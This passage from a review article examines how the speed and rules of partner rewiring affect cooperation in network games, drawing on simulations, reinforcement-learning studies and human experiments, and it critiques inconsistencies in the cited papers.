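Slow recovery makes some results hard to interpret. At a rewiring interval of 100 rounds, Weng and Lee found that the remaining distance to the final level of cooperation shrank roughly as $t^{-0.3}$, where t is the number of rounds, so halving that distance takes about ten times as many rounds. They extended the runs that had clearly not settled after 100,000 rounds, and cooperation at an interval of 100 still stayed below the level at an interval of 1, so stopping too early doesn't fully explain the dip. At an interval of 10,000, though, agents get only about ten chances to rewire in 100,000 rounds, which is probably too few to show where cooperation would end up.

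### Clusters and hubs

Weng and Lee drew pictures of smaller networks with 2,500 agents after 10, 1,000 and 100,000 rounds, again at D = 0.18, colouring each agent by the share of its actions that were cooperative. When agents could rewire every round, small patches of cooperators grew and merged until they dominated the network, with sharp boundaries between them and the remaining defectors. Cooperators and defectors stayed mixed when agents could rewire only every 100 or 10,000 rounds.

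This is what we would expect from the assortment condition, but pictures can't show whether assortment was high enough. Unlike Ezaki and Masuda, Weng and Lee don't report assortment. They report that cluster sizes follow a power law, but none of their figures shows the distribution.

Hubs, the agents with many ties, were especially cooperative when agents could rewire every round, and nearly all hubs ended up cooperating fully. Hubs switched from defection to cooperation at a higher rate than they switched back. When agents could rewire only every 100 rounds, the two rates were about equal regardless of how many ties an agent had, and agents with few ties cooperated much less. At an interval of 10,000 rounds, hubs regained part of their advantage.

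Weng and Lee also report a ratio of these switching rates, but their interpretation of it contradicts their definition. They divide the rate of switching to cooperation by the rate of switching to defection, so a high ratio should favor cooperation. Yet they treat a low ratio among hubs as a sign of protection against defection. The difference between the two rates, which they also report, supports their conclusion about hubs, so the ratio may be inverted.

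### How far do the results carry?

The side-by-side comparison covers only one dilemma strength, and even the wider map stops at D = 0.3, where b/c is still about 4.3. Many of the earlier examples used a game with b/c = 2, which corresponds to D = 1. In that game, cooperators need more than three times as much assortment as they do at D = 0.18. The rules might rank the same way there, but these simulations provide no evidence of that.

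In all the networks, the number of ties per node followed a power law and averaged four. Either property could have affected the results. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the number of neighbours on grids and on networks with hubs, and found that Q-learners cooperated most when they had a moderate number of neighbours.

The arrangement of ties can affect cooperation even when their average number stays the same. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) tested four kinds of fixed network at D = 0.25, all with an average of four ties per agent. On three, agents cooperated often as long as they rarely acted at random. On the fourth, a small-world network with some long-distance ties, cooperation was always low. The agents all shared one neural network, so the result may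 not apply to agents that learn separately, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison of reconnection rules on other networks.

The number of runs is also unclear. Weng and Lee write that each curve in the comparison of fixed and learned leaving averages 30 runs, but in the same paragraph they base the confidence intervals on five. With five runs, the standard error of an average is about 2.4 times as large as with 30. This hardly matters for large differences, such as the one between nearly full cooperation and the baseline, but it matters more for the exact shape of a curve, including the peak at 10.

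Weng and Lee are inconsistent about whether they found a phase transition. In the discussion, they describe "genuine phase transitions" with universal scaling and critical exponents, but in the caption to their map they report no evidence of a sharp phase transition, and they make a similar point in the abstract. To demonstrate one, they would need to test many closely spaced intervals or dilemma strengths and show that the change in cooperation becomes more abrupt as the network grows. They report that cooperation levels stop depending on network size above about 20,000 agents, but that only shows that their networks were large enough. The exponent of 0.3 describes how slowly cooperation recovers at one interval, and slow recovery can occur without a phase transition.

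## How often must agents be able to rewire?

Agents who can rarely change their ties are in effect on a fixed network, where cooperation usually decays. Models suggest that rewiring helps once it is fast enough relative to changes in behaviour, and that the speed needed depends on the game and on how many ties agents have. Results from experiments with people conflict. In one, only the faster of two rewiring rates helped. In another, three changes per player per game were enough. In a third, cooperation held up best at a high rate, but not the highest tested.

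### A race between ties and behaviour

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators, who all start with the same number of ties. At each step, either one agent reconsiders its behaviour or one tie comes up for review. W is the ratio of tie reviews to reconsiderations of behaviour. At W = 0 the network is fixed, and at W = 4 four in five steps are tie reviews.

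Behaviour spreads by the imitation rule described earlier. When a tie comes up for review, an agent wants to keep it if its partner cooperates and leave if its partner defects. Two cooperators stay together. In a mixed tie, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to stay, and whichever earns more is more likely to get its way. Two defectors always break their tie, and the one that earns more is more likely to be the one that finds a new partner.

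An agent that leaves a defector links to one of that defector's other partners, chosen at random from this small neighbourhood. Santos and colleagues argue that this is a better choice than it seems. The defector has also been looking for cooperators, so its other partners may well be cooperators.

The hardest game they tried was a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. With 30 ties per agent, a typical cooperator earns nothing at the start, because it gains 1 from each of 15 cooperators and loses 1 to each of 15 defectors. A typical defector earns 30. But payoffs affect decisions only weakly (K is 200 in the imitation rule), so the cooperator still wins 46% of its disputes with defectors over ties. When it compares its payoff with a defector's, it has a 54% chance of copying the defector. Each comparison favours defection only slightly, so rewiring has time to take effect.

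Cooperators died out when the network was fixed but took over the whole population once W exceeded about 4. On a fixed network with 30 ties per agent, the rule that b/c must exceed the number of neighbours would require a ratio above 30 instead of 2.

The critical value of W rose with the number of ties, which Santos and colleagues expected because agents then have more ties to rewire. It also rose when payoffs had a stronger effect on decisions. So the threshold of 4 applies to one setting, not in general.

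Rewiring at a W of 4 is also slower than it sounds, because each agent has many ties. With 30 ties each, 1,000 agents have 15,000 ties between them. In the time each agent takes to reconsider its behaviour once on average, 4,000 ties, or about 27%, come up for review. With 10 ties per agent, the share would be 80%. This share is easier to compare with experiments than W is, because people in experiments usually reconsider their behaviour once per round.

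The number of ties per agent varied most near the critical W. Few cooperators survived there, and those that did attracted so many ties that they became hubs. At higher W, more cooperators survived and competed for the same ties, so the largest hubs were smaller.

### Very fast rewiring changes the game

When ties change much faster than behaviour, a simple calculation can replace the simulation. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, call their model "active linking". Pairs of agents without a tie form one at some rate, and existing ties break at a rate that depends on who is in them. In the long run, the share of possible ties between types i and j that exist at any moment is

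$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_i\alpha_j}{\alpha_i\alpha_j+\gamma_{ij}}$$

where α measures how eagerly each type seeks ties and γ is the rate at which ties between the two types break. If rewiring is fast enough, each pair goes through many ties before either agent reconsiders its behaviour, so only this average matters. We can then multiply each payoff by the matching φ and treat the population as well mixed.

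In one of the paper's examples, cooperators and defectors are equally eager to form ties, with α = 0.4. Ties between cooperators break at a rate of 0.1, mixed ties at 0.8 and ties between defectors at 0.32. Cooperators are then tied to 62% of other cooperators but only 17% of defectors. With b = 100 and c = 50, the row player's average payoffs per potential partner are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
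|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 31 | −8 |
| **Defect** | 17 | 0 |

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, because defectors soon lose their ties to cooperators. Defecting is still the better reply to a defector. Game theorists call this a coordination game, since each player does best by matching the other. In general, the donation game turns into a coordination game when

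$$r = \frac{\phi_{CC}-\phi_{CD}}{\phi_{CC}} > \frac{c}{b}$$

In the example, r is 0.73 and c/b is 0.5.

A coordination game has two stable outcomes, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. Here cooperators initially need to make up more than about 37% of the population. If there are fewer, they meet too many defectors and die out, however fast agents rewire.

Part of the cooperators' advantage comes from having more ties. When half the population cooperates, 79% of a cooperator's partners cooperate, compared with 33% of a defector's. Assortment is therefore about 0.45, just below the 0.5 that cooperators need in this game to earn more per tie than defectors. Cooperators still earn more in total because they have 1.6 times as many ties as defectors.

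The formula also shows that "faster rewiring" can mean two things with opposite effects. Suppose ties between cooperators last p times as long as mixed ties, and let θ be the rate at which ties form multiplied by the average lifetime of a tie between cooperators. Then Pacheco and colleagues find that

$$r = \frac{p-1}{p+\theta}$$

In the example, p is 8 and θ is 1.6. Breaking mixed ties faster raises p, which helps cooperators. If agents instead form ties ten times as fast, θ rises to 16 and r falls to 0.29. Defecting then yields the highest payoff again, because a defector that loses a partner quickly finds another. Doubling the speed at which ties both form and break changes nothing if rewiring was already much faster than changes in behaviour.

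Pacheco and colleagues started their simulations with 100 agents, all tied to one another and half of them cooperators. At most speeds, the results closely matched the prediction for either very fast or very slow rewiring, and the change from one to the other took place within about a tenfold range. According to the paper's text, ties change more slowly than behaviour in this range, but a figure caption inverts the ratio. This inconsistency makes the range a poor guide to how fast agents need to rewire.

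Russell and colleagues also study the limit of very fast rewiring, in the model where the weight of a tie settles at the average of two agents' levels of cooperation. For a population that starts with only full cooperators and full defectors, they prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c), inclusive. At b = 3c, only a share of exactly half meets this condition, while at b = 5c any share from a quarter to three quarters does. The lower limit arises because cooperators earn more than defectors in total only if their share exceeds c/(b − c).

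Within those limits, the population moves towards full cooperation as agents respond more strongly to payoffs. Even if agents ignore payoffs, a population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors settles at about 61% cooperation, because agents interact more with cooperative partners and so copy them more often. On a fixed network that connects everyone to everyone else, the size of the benefit makes no difference, since cooperators and defectors receive the same benefits.

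Russell and colleagues also let agents' behaviour vary at random. In their simulations, this pushed populations towards cooperation on the fast network and towards defection on the fixed one. But their proof that a stable long-run distribution exists requires far more randomness than the simulations used. Cooperation levels range only from 0 to 1, yet the proof requires a variance above 4 per unit of time, while one of the main simulations used 0.01.

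Neither fast-network model can show that rewiring helps cooperation spread in a population with hardly any cooperators. This limitation matters less for experiments with people, who tend to start out fairly cooperative. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, about 65% of participants cooperated in the first round.

### A benefit only at the faster rate

Rand and colleagues compared two rewiring rates in their 2011 experiment. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and played the donation game with b = 100 and c = 50 in groups of about 20. At the start, a fifth of all possible ties existed, so each player had about four neighbours. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

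Between rounds, the software randomly selected 10% of all pairs in the slower condition and 30% in the faster one. As in Shirado and colleagues' experiment, one randomly chosen member of each selected pair then saw the other's last action and could cut or form the tie without the other's consent. Cooperation declined over time at the 10% rate, as it did on fixed networks, but stayed high and stable at 30%.

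People had little control over their ties at the slower rate. A cooperator with a defecting neighbour had a 5% chance per round of getting to decide about that tie, so the average wait was 20 rounds, while the average game lasted about five. At the faster rate, the average wait was still almost seven rounds, so most cooperators also could not drop a particular defector before the game ended.

Gaining new ties probably mattered more than losing existing ones. In a group of 20, a player with four neighbours has 15 strangers. At the 30% rate, an average of about two strangers per round get to decide whether to link to this player, while only 0.6 neighbours get to decide whether to leave. So a player who defects mostly misses out on new partners rather than losing current ones. At the 10% rate, the averages fall to fewer than one stranger and 0.2 neighbours.

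This fits the conclusion Jordan and colleagues draw from their reanalysis, that defectors in the faster condition were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. They suggest that people cooperated to attract new partners. The evidence is mixed, since over all rounds combined, defectors in that condition still switched more often when more of their neighbours cooperated. Cooperators were more likely to start defecting when more of their neighbours defected, even in the faster condition.

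Losing partners also seems to have changed people's behaviour. According to the Harvard Gazette (2011), Rand said that people who were uncooperative at first were twice as likely to become cooperative after others cut them off. This comparison is more informative than it would be in everyday life because the software chose at random which ties could be changed, so being cut off was partly luck. But the other player still chose whether to cut the tie, so the people who lost ties may have differed from those who kept them.

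### Gains from a handful of changes

Wang and colleagues tested many more combinations of rates. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and each player started with five partners, either in separate groups of six or on a random network. Players could make up to one, three or five changes after every round, every three rounds or every six rounds. For each change, a player either cut a link or proposed one to another player.

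In Wang and colleagues' experiment, cooperation declined steadily on fixed networks but stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game when players could change ties every round or every three rounds. A single change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. Faster rewiring raised it further, but each increase in the rate added less than the one before, and there was no sign of a threshold.

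Letting players rewire every six rounds raised cooperation much less. Since the game ended after round 12, these players had only one chance to change ties. If they started in separate groups of six, their cooperation was not significantly higher than on a fixed network. If they started on a random network, it was higher only when they could make three or five changes.

Cooperation started higher than on fixed networks, before anyone had changed a tie. Sorting can't explain this, so people must have expected to gain partners by cooperating or lose them by defecting. Many had played before, since only 108 people took part in the 94 games, each playing about 21 times on average.

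Players rarely punished defectors by cutting ties with them. Cuts made up only about 10% of changes, and the rest were new ties or proposals. Yet cooperators had more ties to each other, and fewer to defectors, than they would have had by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cooperators avoiding defectors when looking for partners and to defectors rarely approaching cooperators.

The payoffs partly explain why players kept bad ties. A new tie to a cooperator earned a cooperator 4 points, while cutting a tie to a defector saved only 1. A player with a limited number of changes therefore gained more by adding a cooperator than by cutting a defector. But by round 4, players who could make three or five changes per round had formed almost every possible tie, so they could cut defectors without giving up new ties. Cooperators still didn't cut them. They started to defect instead, and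 defection spread through the group.

Instead of cutting ties, a player could defect and keep them all, earning 7 points from each remaining cooperator and 1 from each defector. This made a dense network tempting to exploit, especially near the end of the game. Cooperation collapsed in the last rounds in all versions with the original payoffs.

Wang and colleagues then changed two payoffs. A cooperator now lost 5 points to a defector instead of 1, and two defectors lost 1 point each instead of gaining 1. Cutting a link to a defector now saved a cooperator more points than a link to a new cooperator earned. Cuts rose from 10% to 22% of link changes. In seven of the nine games with rewiring, more than 90% of players cooperated in at least nine of the 12 rounds.

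This result is striking because the new payoffs also made cooperation riskier. Players still added ties quickly in the early rounds. Towards the end, when defection began to spread, they cut ties as fast as they could, and cooperators separated themselves from defectors. Allowing one change per round again produced most of the gain. Allowing 23 changes per round, enough to reconsider every other player, produced no more cooperation than allowing five changes.

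### When faster was worse

Shirado and colleagues tested the full range of rewiring rates with a design close to that of Rand and colleagues. They ran ten sessions at each of nine rates: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 and 100% of pairs per round. Groups averaged 17 people and played 15 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Each person took part in only one session.

Cooperation was most stable at the 70% rate and declined visibly at 0%, 30% and 100%. Shirado and colleagues call this a "Goldilocks" effect. They put more weight on the curve's rise and fall than on the exact location of its peak, which is sensible with ten sessions per rate.

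Early in a session, people wanted more ties and often linked even to people who had just defected. Once they had more partners, they more often refused or cut ties to defectors, and defectors did this especially often. At every rewiring rate above zero, the networks moved towards having 60% to 70% of all possible ties. They reached this density in the first round at the highest rates but only by the ninth round at a rate of 10%.

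Shirado and colleagues attribute the peak to changes in the ties between cooperators and defectors. At low rates, players formed these ties faster than they cut them, so cooperators had more and more defecting neighbours. At rates from 70% to 90%, cooperators could cut these ties faster than defectors formed new ones. At 100%, cooperators could no longer keep up, and some switched to defecting, the only response they had left.

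This matters because of how people react to their neighbours. In the curves that Shirado and colleagues fitted to their data, a cooperator has a 50% chance of switching to defection when 42% of their neighbours cooperate. A defector reaches a 50% chance of switching to cooperation only when 86% of their neighbours cooperate.

Suppose 65% of a group cooperates, as at the start of these sessions, and everyone has the same mix of neighbours. The curves predict that 24% of cooperators will defect in the next round and 37% of defectors will cooperate. Because there are more cooperators than defectors, cooperation falls by about 2.6 percentage points. If the group stayed unsorted, cooperation would keep falling until it reached about 16%. With assortment of 0.5, the loss in the next round would be only about 0.4 points. This calculation assumes that everyone is average and has the same number of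 ties, but it suggests that sorting can nearly stop the decline without making anyone more generous.

Some defectors kept defecting no matter how many ties they lost. Shirado and colleagues describe them as parasitic and think they did the most damage at very high rewiring rates, where they could keep returning to cooperators. Conditional cooperators who met them began to defect too. Players saw only what someone had done in the last round, so they could not tell a committed defector from a cooperator who was retaliating.

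*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) gives a reason why defectors might be more willing to rewire than cooperators. It gave each agent in the Santos model its own willingness to rewire, which others could copy along with its behaviour. Two cooperators are both content to stay together, but a defector can't find a partner that is also content, because cooperators want to leave it and it wants to leave other defectors. Fast rewiring spread among defectors whatever the temptation to defect, but it spread strongly among cooperators only when the two types were closely matched.

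When Van Segbroeck and colleagues held these rewiring speeds constant instead, cooperation did better if defectors were slower than cooperators and worse if they were faster. Even when defectors rewired at full speed and cooperators never did, cooperation survived more easily than on a fixed network. The defectors' search for partners made the network uneven, which helped the cooperators who became hubs.

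Shirado and colleagues' explanation of the decline at 100% is incomplete. The software was equally likely to pick the cooperator or the defector in a mixed pair, so a higher rewiring rate increased cooperators' chances to cut ties and defectors' chances to form them by the same proportion. So people must have used their chances differently when they had more of them.

The network may have filled with ties too early. At 100%, every pair came up for rewiring after the first round, when people were still eager for ties and had seen each other act only once. Cooperators may have acquired many defecting neighbours at once and begun to defect before they could cut those ties. An experiment could test this by starting at a low rewiring rate and raising it to 100% after a few rounds. If cooperation then held up, the early rush for ties would be the cause, rather than the high rate itself.

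### Why do the experiments disagree?

The three studies use "rate" to mean different things, so the table converts each rate into the average number of ties a player gets to decide about per round.

| | Rand and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shirado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who picks the possible partner** | Software, at random | The player | Software, at random |
| **Consent to a new tie** | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
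| **Payoffs** | Donation game, b = 100, c = 50 | Two defectors gain 1 each at first, lose 1 each later | Donation game, b = 100, c = 50 |
| **Meaning of "rate"** | Share of pairs drawn per round | Changes allowed per turn, and rounds between turns | Share of pairs drawn per round |
| **Decisions per player per round** | 1 at the 10% rate, 3 at 30% | From 0.2 to 5, and up to 23 with the later payoffs | 0.4 at the 5% rate, 6 at 70%, 8 at 100% |
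| **Length** | 80% chance of another round | 12 rounds | 15 rounds, unannounced |
| **Behaviour shown** | Last round | Up to five rounds | Last round |
| **Effect of a higher rate** | Helps at 30% but not at 10% | Always helps, but less and less | Helps up to about 70%, then hurts |

Free choice of partner probably explains why so few changes were enough in Wang and colleagues' games. Cooperation rose substantially when their players had only one decision per round, but it didn't rise in Rand and colleagues' games at the 10% rate, where players had about as many. A player who can choose which tie to change will choose the one that matters most, while a random draw will often pick a tie that is already fine or a stranger the player doesn't want. Wang and colleagues credit their larger effects to free choice together with mutual consent.

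Consent is the most plausible reason why high rates did no harm in those games. Suppose players in the donation game always rewire in their own interest, so that cooperators link only to cooperators and cut ties to defectors, while defectors link to cooperators. If ties need no consent, a cooperator and a defector are equally likely to decide whether they have a tie. In the long run, they have one half of the time, whatever the rewiring rate, while two cooperators always have one. With b = 100 and c = 50, a player then nets an average of 50 from each cooperator, whether by cooperating (100 − 50) or by defecting (half of 100). In the terms of the active-linking model, r equals c/b, so cooperating never earns more than defecting.

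If new ties need consent, cooperators refuse ties with defectors and cut existing ones as soon as they get the chance. Defectors end up earning nothing, and this happens sooner when rewiring is faster. Among real players, cooperators accepted some defectors, but defectors seldom approached them.

This calculation explains why faster rewiring can keep helping cooperation when ties need consent, but it doesn't produce a peak at 70% when ties can form without it. It also implies that higher earnings alone can't explain the cooperation at the 70% rate. People may have cooperated because most of their neighbours did, as the fitted curves suggest.

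Another difference, which Shirado and colleagues point out, is that Wang and colleagues' players took part repeatedly and could learn from one game to the next. Experience may have raised cooperation overall, but it is less likely to explain the effect of the rewiring rate, because the same pool of people played at all rates in random order. Wang and colleagues also adjusted for experience in their analysis.

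Payoffs are the only one of these differences that any of the three studies tested, and they clearly matter. In Wang and colleagues' games, the share of changes that were cuts more than doubled when new payoffs made players lose more by keeping a defector. But the original payoffs can't explain the absence of a peak, because cooperation didn't fall at high rates under the new payoffs either. Even 23 changes per round, almost three times as many decisions as in Shirado and colleagues' fastest condition, didn't reduce cooperation.

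None of these studies varied consent or the choice of partner while holding everything else constant. A direct test would repeat Shirado and colleagues' sessions at rewiring rates of 30%, 70% and 100%, with and without mutual consent. If the lack of consent explains the decline in cooperation at 100%, the decline should disappear when players can refuse new ties. A second test could keep ties one-sided but let players choose whom to approach. This might make high rates more harmful, because defectors could target the most reliable cooperators.

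The two most similar experiments also had different results. At a rate of 30%, cooperation stayed stable in Rand and colleagues' groups but declined in Shirado and colleagues', although both used the same payoffs, one-sided ties and random pairs. The length of the games might explain this, since a slow decline is easier to see over 15 rounds than over about five. Players who know that a game could end after any round may also behave differently from players who know nothing about its length. Until someone tests rates of 10% and 30% over the same number of rounds, the 30% result from 2011 is weak evidence for a threshold between them.

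In Weng and Lee's simulations of learning agents, cooperator-seeking did best at the fastest rate, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The main danger of fast rewiring, in Shirado and colleagues' account, is that defectors leave their partners to chase cooperators, and the simulated defectors probably couldn't do that. All three human experiments also let people form ties for free, which encourages them to collect partners early and choose among them later.

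## Is it enough to drop bad partners and draw new ones at random?

An agent that leaves defectors needs to know only what its own partner just did. If leaving were enough to sustain cooperation, agents wouldn't need reputations or labels to judge strangers. Under the simplest such rule, Out-for-Tat, a player stays with a partner only if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

### How random draws can sort agents

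Suppose half of a large population always cooperates and the other half always defects. Everyone has one partner at a time and follows Out-for-Tat, and agents that have just split up form a pool and draw new partners from it at random. In the first round, half of the cooperators meet another cooperator and stay with it. The other half enter the pool along with all the defectors, so only a third of the pool cooperates. That share falls to a quarter after the second round and a fifth after the third.

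| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators whose partner cooperates** | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| **Defectors whose partner cooperates** | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| **Assortment** | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Over 20 rounds, assortment averages 0.74, so cooperators earn more than defectors if b/c is above about 1.4. Nobody has looked for a cooperator.

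In the tie-counting model, this kind of leaving kept assortment at zero, because agents could have any number of ties and defectors ended up with fewer partners instead of worse ones. Here everyone has exactly one partner, so cooperators in good pairs are no longer available and the defectors are left with each other.

### A condition for selfish learners

The agents in this example never change their behaviour. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) examines whether Out-for-Tat would lead selfish learners to cooperate.

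Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating, whatever its partner did. It plays an episode of H rounds, starting with a random partner from the population. After each round, a fixed rule determines whether it keeps its partner or draws another from the whole population. At the end of the episode, it updates its probability of cooperating by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that makes an action more likely the more reward followed it. The payoffs are those of the donation game with c added to each, so an agent receives b if its partner cooperates, plus c if it defects.

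Under two of the rules, always stay and always switch, an agent's action doesn't affect who its next partner will be. Partners don't react to the action either, so cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c every round and gains it nothing. Russell, Leung and Turrini prove that the population then converges to pure defection, whatever mix it starts with. For always staying, the proof depends on partners not reacting, because agents that could answer defection with defection might learn to cooperate in a permanent pair.

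Out-for-Tat makes the next partner depend on the current action. Suppose an episode has two rounds and the average cooperation rate in the population is m.

If the agent defects in the first round, it always draws a new partner, which cooperates with probability m. If the agent cooperates, the result depends on its first partner's cooperation rate, y. With probability y, this partner also cooperates, stays, and cooperates again with probability y. With probability 1 − y, it defects, and the agent draws a new partner that cooperates with probability m. Averaged over all possible first partners, the chance of a cooperating partner in the second round is

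$$\mathrm{E}[y^2] + (1-m)\,m = m + (\mathrm{E}[y^2]-m^2) = m + V$$

where V is the variance of cooperation rates in the population. Cooperating in the first round therefore costs c and raises the expected payoff in the second round by bV. Cooperating in the second round costs another c and brings nothing, because the episode is over. The same probability governs both rounds, so the two effects add up, and agents learn to cooperate more if

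$$bV > 2c$$

Variance matters because a partner that has just cooperated probably cooperates often. If everyone cooperates at the same rate, that partner is no better than a stranger, so there is no point in keeping it.

For example, if half of the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the variance is 0.16. With b = 1, the cost c must then be below 0.08. This is demanding, since b/c must be above 12.5.

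The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1/4, so with two rounds b must be more than 8c. The paper gives the requirement as b > 4c, but its own formula implies the stricter bound. In fact, b must exceed 8c by some margin, because the variance reaches 1/4 only if half of the agents always cooperate and half always defect, and such agents learn nothing because they never try the other action.

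Longer episodes help cooperators. Russell, Leung and Turrini prove that under Out-for-Tat, cooperating never leads to worse partners later, so a population that meets the condition for two rounds also meets it for more. If half of the agents always cooperate and half always defect, b/c must exceed 8 for cooperators to earn more over a two-round episode, but only 2.5 over ten rounds.

The same condition limits how far cooperation can rise. As agents become more cooperative, they become more alike, and the incentive disappears once the variance falls to 2c/b. In the earlier population with rates of 90% and 10%, with b = 1 and c = 0.05, learning stops when one half cooperates about 95% of the time and the other half about 31%, according to the paper's equation for the average change. Average cooperation has then risen from 50% to 63%.

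### Why keeping defectors together works equally well

Reverse Out-for-Tat keeps a pair together only if both defected, yet over two rounds it gives agents the same incentive to cooperate as Out-for-Tat.

Under the reverse of Out-for-Tat, an agent that cooperates in the first round always draws a new partner, which cooperates with probability m. An agent that defects keeps its partner if the partner also defected, and a partner that has just defected probably defects often. Averaged over all partners, the defector's chance of having a cooperating partner in the second round falls to m − V. The gap between cooperating and defecting is therefore V, as before, but it now arises because defectors get worse partners than average, whereas under Out-for-Tat it arises because cooperators get better ones.

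The reverse rule is worse for the agents, though. Whatever an agent's own cooperation rate, its chance of having a cooperating partner in the second round is lower by V than under the other rule (16 percentage points in the example). An agent free to choose would hardly want to stay with a partner that had just defected, so someone would probably have to enforce the reverse rule.

### Luck can supply the variance

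Russell, Leung and Turrini checked their equations against simulations of 1,000 agents with b = 3, c = 0.1 and two rounds per episode. Defection took over when agents always stayed with their partners and also when they always switched. Under Out-for-Tat and its reverse, the population split into a cluster of cooperators and a cluster of defectors.

This is more than the variance condition predicts. With these payoffs, the variance has to exceed 0.067, but the agents' starting rates came from a distribution with a variance of only 0.05. On average, agents should at first have learned to defect.

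The likely explanation is noise. A partner's cooperation is worth 30 times as much as an agent saves by defecting, so an agent's reward depends mostly on whether its partners happened to cooperate. But the learning rule reinforces whatever the agent was doing at the time. Agents that started out alike therefore begin to behave differently, which creates the variance that Out-for-Tat needs. The paper supports this explanation with a test in which every agent started at exactly 50%, making the variance zero. A higher learning rate alone was enough to produce a cluster of cooperators.

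The condition describes the average pressure for or against cooperation at a given moment, and a population that fails it at first may meet it later. But a b/c of 30 is very favorable to cooperation, and the simulations don't show that luck would also save cooperation at a lower ratio.

### Learning to choose and learning to leave

These agents had to follow whatever rule the modellers gave them. Other researchers have let agents learn the rule as well.

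*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) is an early example of agents learning to choose their partners. Each agent saw every other agent's last action and picked one to play with, and the chosen agent could not refuse. When the software paired agents at random instead, they all learned to defect.

Partner choice led to cooperation only in combination with retaliation. Agents first learned to choose cooperators in order to exploit them. Cooperators therefore played more often, and they lost nothing by it because no payoff was negative. Some agents then learned to defect against partners that had just defected, so exploitation stopped being worthwhile. After about 15,000 episodes, mutual cooperation predominated, and most agents played Tit-for-Tat, copying their partner's last move.

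In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) tested whether agents would learn ostracism, meaning connecting to cooperators and disconnecting from defectors. There were only two agents, so neither could choose a new partner. They played a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 whenever both wanted to connect, and an agent that left its partner earned nothing until they reconnected.

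Two agents that learned everything from scratch ended up defecting. When they could rewire every other round, they chose to connect about 85% of the time, whether the other agent had cooperated or defected. But when one agent always cooperated and both could rewire every round, the cooperator learned to connect 63.4% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 39.9% of the time after its partner had defected. Mutual cooperation dipped halfway through training and then recovered, but it collapsed when the agents had half as many chances to rewire.

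Ueshima and colleagues also forced one agent to practise ostracism while both agents learned whether to cooperate. Cooperation rarely arose. This makes sense, because the threat of leaving only works if the partner wants the agent to stay, and a partner has little reason to keep an agent that defects.

### Learning to leave in a larger population

With more agents, an agent that leaves its partner might get a better one. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), 20 agents learned only whether to stay or leave and whether to cooperate. Either partner could end the pairing, and the software then matched all single agents at random. Each episode lasted 20 rounds.

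Agents learned to defect within the first 500 episodes. Over the next few thousand, many learned to stay with cooperators and leave defectors. Researchers who study learned rules also call this rule Out-for-Tat. If both partners follow it and either can leave, a pair stays together only if both cooperated, as in the original definition. Agents learned to cooperate later, and mutual cooperation became more common than mutual defection only after about 20,000 episodes. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and the share settled at around 85% in longer runs. By that stage, defectors made most of the decisions to leave.

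Leung and Turrini suggest that agents learn to leave defectors before they learn to cooperate because leaving is easier. An agent loses nothing by leaving a defector, but it benefits from cooperating only once others reciprocate. When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation rose sooner but ended at a similar level, above 80%. Agents that had a random partner every round learned to defect.

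This is good evidence that agents don't need to choose their partners, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving. According to the paper's pseudocode, an agent sees its new partner's last action before deciding whether to cooperate, so it can defect against a stranger that has just defected against someone else. The study also has no condition with permanent pairs. Some agents learned to stay with any partner and play Tit-for-Tat, which might sustain some cooperation even if nobody could leave.

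*Defection at first sight*, a later 2026 study by Russell, Leung and Turrini, removed agents' prior information about strangers. Agents still learned Out-for-Tat as a way to avoid exploitation, and cooperation still emerged, so it does not require a record of strangers' behaviour.

### Learning to leave on a network

An agent with many ties can't devote itself to one good partner. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (2024), Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini let agents in the model of Santos and colleagues learn when to cut a tie. Cooperation and defection still spread by imitation. After a cut, one of the two agents got a new partner drawn at random from the whole population.

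More than 90% of the agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first fifth of the run, at every rewiring speed shown. Defection still spread when rewiring was slow relative to imitation, but when rewiring was fast enough, the whole population cooperated, even in a donation game with b/c = 2. Drawing new partners at random from everyone led to the same outcome as the original model's local search, so local search was apparently not essential.

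Cooperation took hold at lower rewiring speeds when Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat than when agents had to learn it, and the difference grew with the number of ties per agent. At very high speeds, however, the imposed rule worked less well. Cooperators had cut so many ties to defectors that some defectors were left in pairs, tied only to each other. These pairs couldn't separate, because the model doesn't let agents cut their last tie, and they had no cooperators to imitate.

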